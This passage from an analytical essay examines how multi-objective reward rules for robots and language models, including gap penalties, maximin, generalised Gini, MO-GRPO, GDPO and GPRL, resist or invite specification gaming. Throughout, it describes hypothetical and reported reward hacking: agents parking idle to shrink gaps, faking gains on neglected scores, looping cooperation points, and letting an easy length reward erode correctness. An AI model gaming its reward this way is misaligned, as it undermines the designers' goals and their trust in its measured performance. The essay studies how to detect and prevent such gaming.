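The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the same problem for people in *Equality or Priority?* (1991), which discusses the principle that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. This principle gives no reason to prefer a community where everyone is equally well off to one where everyone is equally badly off. Lang notes in *Levelling down revisited* that it also seems to imply that any route to equality removes the badness of inequality, even one that harms the better off and helps nobody. The levelling-down objection is that such a change is not an improvement in any respect.

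Most people who value equality also value well-being, and Parfit calls them pluralists. They would typically rank a society with everyone at 150 below one with half its people at 199 and half at 200, but above one with half at 101 and half at 200. In harder cases, he finds no principled way to weigh the two values. The robot's operator has the same difficulty choosing λ. If we subtract λ times the gap from the average, any λ between about 0.005 and 49.5 reproduces both rankings. But every λ above 0.5 rewards levelling down in a society split into two equal halves, so intuitions about these cases are a poor guide to a safe penalty.

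Parfit (2012) argues that egalitarians do not escape the levelling-down objection just by judging levelling down to be worse overall, because a moral theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better. An operator can ignore this stricter test because nobody values equality between speed and battery charge for its own sake. The slow robot only needs to receive a lower reward than policy A.

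Engineers who try to make machine-learning systems fair to different groups of people often level down, which means they close a gap by making the system worse for the group it served best, without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to this in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. Suppose a screening system detects 90 per cent of cancers in one group and 60 per cent in another. Engineers could close the gap by missing 30 more cancers out of every 100 in the first group. Mittelstadt and colleagues attribute the problem to defining fairness only as a small difference between groups, which leaves engineers nothing else to correct. They propose minimum rate constraints instead, which require an acceptable level for every group, such as detecting 80 per cent of cancers. If the warehouse operator likewise required at least 0.5 on every score, policy A would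 fail on three objectives and the slow robot on all four.

### Favouring the lowest score

Parfit's alternative to egalitarianism, the Priority View, holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. A benefit to someone well off still counts for something, because the view doesn't treat inequality as bad in itself. Several rules for combining objectives work similarly.

Maximin ranks policies by their lowest score. Leximin also starts with the lowest score, but it breaks ties by comparing the second lowest, then the third, and so on. The generalised Gini welfare function, which Siddique and colleagues used to train policies, sorts the scores so that x₍₁₎ is the lowest and x₍K₎ the highest, and computes

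W = w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + w_K x₍K₎, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ w_K ≥ 0

A concave utility, such as the logarithm, builds in diminishing returns. The table applies these rules to policy A and the slow robot.

| Rule | Policy A | Slow robot | Effect of levelling down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minus half the gap | 0.15 | 0.30 | Raises the reward |
| Mazziotta-Pareto index | 0.30 | 0.30 | None |
| Maximin | 0.30 | 0.30 | None |
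| Leximin | Ranked higher | Ranked lower | Lowers the rank |
| Generalised Gini (weights 7/16, 5/16, 3/16, 1/16) | 0.34 | 0.30 | Lowers the reward |
| Sum of logarithms | −3.72 | −4.82 | Lowers the reward |

Levelling down can't satisfy the last three rules, because each counts a loss of speed as a loss. Maximin treats slowing down and keeping speed as equally good, so an agent trained on it has no reason to prefer either. Leximin breaks this tie, but no single-number score can reproduce its ranking of all possible vectors, so it is awkward to train on.

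The weights in the table make the generalised Gini function equal to the average score times one minus the Gini coefficient, the correction that Jaques and colleagues applied to a group's reward. A reward with a small gap penalty is also a generalised Gini function. With four objectives and a λ of 0.1, its weights are 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15, from the lowest score to the highest. A penalty on dispersion therefore need not be a mistake, as long as the reward still rises with every score.

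*Multi-objective Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2017) shows that an agent can learn to optimise this function by trial and error. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options whose average results it doesn't know. Here each choice returns several costs, so lower totals are better and the function gives the most weight to the highest cost. The algorithm keeps a probability for each option, gradually shifts these probabilities towards the mix that its estimates favour, and continues to explore. With high probability, the difference between its result and that of the best possible mix shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of choices. No algorithm can guarantee a better rate, apart from a logarithmic factor.

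One test of the method used a controller that tries to wear out a battery's cells evenly. Anonymity is reasonable in this case because the cells are interchangeable. Because the function applies to average costs, it can also reward alternating between options. Suppose two options have costs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the function gives the larger cost a weight of 1 and the smaller a weight of 0.5. Either option alone scores 1, but using each half the time scores 0.75, which is better because these are costs. Alternating is suitable for a battery, but not for a robot if it means endangering people on half its days.

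Concave utilities have problems of their own near zero. Policy B, which scores 0.6 on three objectives and 0 on distance from people, has a logarithmic total of minus infinity, as does a robot that scores 0 on everything. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, propose a function that avoids this:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

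Policy B now gets 1.41 and the useless robot gets 0. Losses also count for much more than gains. In small grid puzzles with one reward for performance and one for avoiding side effects, agents using this function learned faster than agents using a threshold method. But the function's output depends on the units used. A penalty of −0.5 becomes −0.65, while the same penalty recorded as −5 in units a tenth the size becomes −147.

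All these rules also reward parking in an empty corner. Suppose a robot on the shortcut, which scores (1.00, 0.90, 0.90, 0.20), parks for 40 per cent of the day. If parking earns 0 for speed and 1 for distance and leaves the other scores unchanged, the robot's average scores become (0.60, 0.90, 0.90, 0.52). The gap falls from 0.80 to 0.38, the minimum rises from 0.20 to 0.52, and the generalised Gini function and the sum of logarithms both rise. The robot still comes as close to people as before whenever it moves.

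### Can concave scoring rule out gaming?

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, revised November 2025) makes a much stronger claim for concave scoring: specification gaming "should not be possible" in its grid worlds because the scoring is concave and covers several objectives. Agents in these worlds eat, drink, avoid injury, collect gold and silver, and share resources.

The scoring blocks the crudest strategies. An agent loses points for eating too much or too little, and food does not make up for thirst. With the optional setting that gives gold and silver diminishing returns, hoarding only one of them is wasteful. Pihlakas also argues that bounded objectives reduce the incentive for extreme actions, which is plausible because an agent that has eaten enough gains nothing by eating more.

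But concave scoring gives no general protection against gaming when the scores leave out something the designer wants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers any continuous reward that rises with each attribute it includes, so it covers a sum of logarithms. In their website example, maximising ln(revenue) + ln(engagement) leads to 7.07 for each and 0 for diversity and community well-being, just as maximising the plain sum does. The theorem doesn't directly cover food and drink, because more of them is sometimes worse. If the scores include everything the designer wants and measure it accurately, the stated reward is the true reward, so gaming is impossible by definition, whether or not the scoring is concave.

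One of Pihlakas's own environments leaves a goal out of its score. It is meant to test whether an agent avoids exhausting a renewable food supply, but it scores the agent only on food. Over a long run, an agent that eats everything will go hungry, but near the end of a run it can eat all the food on the map without losing points.

A flawed score is also dangerous under a concave rule. With logarithms, raising a score from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising one from 0.8 to 1.0 adds 0.22. If an agent can fake either improvement, it gains about three times as much by faking the one in its neglected objective. In Pihlakas's worlds, an agent earns a cooperation point each time it lets another agent reach resources. Depending on how the program counts these events, two agents might collect points by repeatedly stepping aside for each other, much as the boat did by circling its three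 targets.

An agent may also ignore concave scoring. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found that language models pursued only one objective despite diminishing returns.

### Giving each reward an equal pull

Another approach is to balance the influence that each reward has on training, instead of the scores themselves. MO-GRPO, the method of separate normalisation from Ichihara and colleagues, gives each response in a group the advantage

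A = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − meanᵢ) / sdᵢ

where Rᵢ is the response's reward on objective i, and meanᵢ and sdᵢ are the average and standard deviation of that reward across the group. If the K rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, each reward's correlation with the advantage is 1/√K.

The method also makes the units of each reward matter much less, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves the advantage unchanged. On a simulated robot arm with four targets, MO-GRPO earned 1.48 per step, compared with 1.29 for ordinary GRPO and about 1.76 for the best possible policy. When the researchers made one reward much noisier, MO-GRPO earned 1.40 and GRPO earned 1.14.

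In the English-to-Japanese translation task where Llama sometimes left the text in English, MO-GRPO raised both rewards slightly, to 0.66 for accuracy and 0.69 for readability, a gap of 0.03 compared with 0.30 for GRPO. A separate judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 35.6 per cent for GRPO's. This is good evidence that balancing the influence of rewards can prevent one kind of gaming, but weaker evidence that balanced scores mean good translations. With Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed at 0.67 and readability rose only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the judge preferred the new translations 88.8 per cent of the time, so the two rewards evidently missed most of what the judge liked.

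Equal pull can also bring training almost to a halt. For two rewards with a correlation of r, the theorem by Ichihara and colleagues gives each reward a correlation with the advantage of

√((1 + r) / 2)

MO-GRPO normalises each reward before adding them together. With two rewards whose correlation is r, each has a correlation of √((1 + r)/2) with the sum. This is 0.71 when r is 0 but only 0.22 when r is −0.9, and if the rewards are exact opposites, their normalised values cancel. In an instruction-following task, one reward tended to favour long answers and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. MO-GRPO raised Llama's score on the first from 5.26 to 5.28 and left its score on the second at 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter. It may be if the untrained model already strikes the best balance, but otherwise the training has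 missed a possible improvement.

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) reached nearly the same formula in *GDPO* while addressing a different problem. Ordinary GRPO loses information because it adds rewards before normalising them. With two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, even though the better response now satisfies both objectives instead of one. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. It then normalises again across the whole training batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

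When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to use software tools, GDPO produced better results than GRPO on both objectives. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO, against 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted responses was 80.7 per cent, against 76.3 per cent.

### An easy reward can still take over

Liu and colleagues also report that models tended to maximise the easier reward first under both GRPO and GDPO. They trained several models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The smallest model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. GDPO recovered more of the lost accuracy than GRPO, but not always all of it.

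The table shows how DeepSeek-R1-7B did on AIME, a set of hard competition problems. In the last two rows, a response earned the length reward only if it was also correct. The Gini coefficients compare accuracy with the share of responses within the limit.

| Training | Accuracy | Responses within the limit | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 14.4% | 0.29 |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 97.9% | 0.16 |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 99.8% | 0.15 |
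| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 70.8% | 0.07 |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 87.7% | 0.10 |

Training with GDPO halved the Gini coefficient but lowered accuracy in mathematics by 2.3 percentage points. An engineer who chose the model with the most even scores would pick the one in the fourth row, which is less accurate than the untrained model. A company might accept a few more wrong answers in return for much shorter ones, so this isn't necessarily gaming.

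Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often responses exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the constraint. Making the length reward conditional on correctness worked better, and changes to the weight then had more predictable effects.

Giving objectives equal influence can override a designer's view of how much each one matters. A designer who thinks brevity matters a hundredth as much as correctness might multiply the brevity reward by 0.01, but MO-GRPO cancels this factor as it would any other change of units. GDPO avoids this problem by applying its weights after normalising. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a similar effect in agents trained with GRPO and a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. Normalisation cancelled the bonus's small coefficient, so the bonus influenced training at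 full strength.

The training logs in *What Broke & Why* show even worse results. None of four GDPO variants did better than a method that made the secondary rewards depend on correctness. The first, with five rewards, failed because normalising them all diluted the correctness signal. Two others learned nothing, and one was unstable. One of these runs also ran out of memory, so the comparison reflects programming difficulties as well as the method. The results still agree with the experiments by Li and colleagues, in which neither the minimum rule nor MO-GRPO stopped an easy reward from dominating.

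A different design can give one objective priority without discarding the other's signal. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates separately how each reward would change the model's parameters. When the change for brevity would work against correctness, the method removes the conflicting part of that change and leaves the change for correctness intact. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 66.7 per cent, the highest of the methods compared. However, it also gave credit for brevity only among correct responses, and this conditioning may explain part of the gain.

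Fang and colleagues treated helpfulness and safety as equally important. GDPO scored only slightly higher than GRPO on both, with 5.17 against 5.11 for helpfulness and 6.44 against 6.41 for safety, while their own method scored 5.59 and 6.90. Equalising the influence of each reward was therefore not the best way to improve both objectives, even when they were treated as equally important.

### Resisting gains on a single axis

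*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) extends separate normalisation to open-ended writing, which has no predefined list of rewards. Its method, GPRL, uses a model trained on human preferences to compare responses along three learned axes. These correspond roughly to helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. GPRL normalises the advantage on each axis and adds the results with weights that depend on the prompt.

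They give a condition under which this resists gaming. Compare a balanced policy with an exploiter that does better on axis m and worse on every other axis. Write Aₗ for a policy's normalised advantage on axis l and λₗ for the weight on that axis. The balanced policy has the higher total if

Σ_{l≠m} λₗ (Aₗ(balanced) − Aₗ(exploiter)) > λₘ (Aₘ(exploiter) − Aₘ(balanced))

so the exploiter's weighted losses have to exceed its weighted gain. With three equal weights of 1, an exploiter that gains 1.5 on verbosity and loses 0.8 on each of the other axes comes out behind. If it loses only 0.5 on each, it comes out ahead. The condition follows directly from adding the axes together, so it guarantees nothing until someone shows that it holds. Umer and colleagues argue that normalising makes this more likely by limiting how much one axis can contribute. They acknowledge that GPRL can't recover a quality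 that the preference model doesn't represent, and that normalising will amplify the preference model's biases.

GPRL also includes a monitor that acts on imbalance during training. For each axis, it calculates the share αₗ of the total variance between responses, and compares these shares with their starting values αₗ(0):

drift = Σ αₗ ln(αₗ / αₗ(0))

If the starting shares are equal, this is Theil's T applied to the variances. When drift passes a threshold, the program lowers the weight on axes whose share has grown, raises it on the others, and holds the model closer to its original behaviour.

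Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPRL achieved a win rate of 56.51 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses another language model to compare answers and corrects the score for length. GRPO with a single-number reward scored 41.92 per cent. This comparison somewhat overstates GPRL's advantage, because GRPO had peaked earlier and was declining. The monitor had little effect in the first pass through the training prompts, but its benefit was 3.67 percentage points by the third pass and 8.65 by the fifth.

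These results are the best evidence that engineers can usefully act on a dispersion statistic. But the monitor measures differences between responses, which can disappear once an exploit is complete, so it has to catch the exploit while it is spreading. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B, one of the mathematics models Li and colleagues used, gave correct answers 6.8 per cent of the time and negative answers 0.7 per cent of the time. If those rates were the same for every problem, negative answers would supply about 10 per cent of the total variance. Halfway through the exploit's spread, with 50 per cent negative answers and 15 per cent correct ones, negative answers would supply about 66 per cent. In the fully gamed model, where almost every answer is negative, they would supply only 5 per cent.

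Setting the threshold very low does not solve this problem. Umer and colleagues found that a very sensitive monitor did worse than no monitor, because it pulled the model back towards its starting point before the model could learn legitimate differences between the axes.
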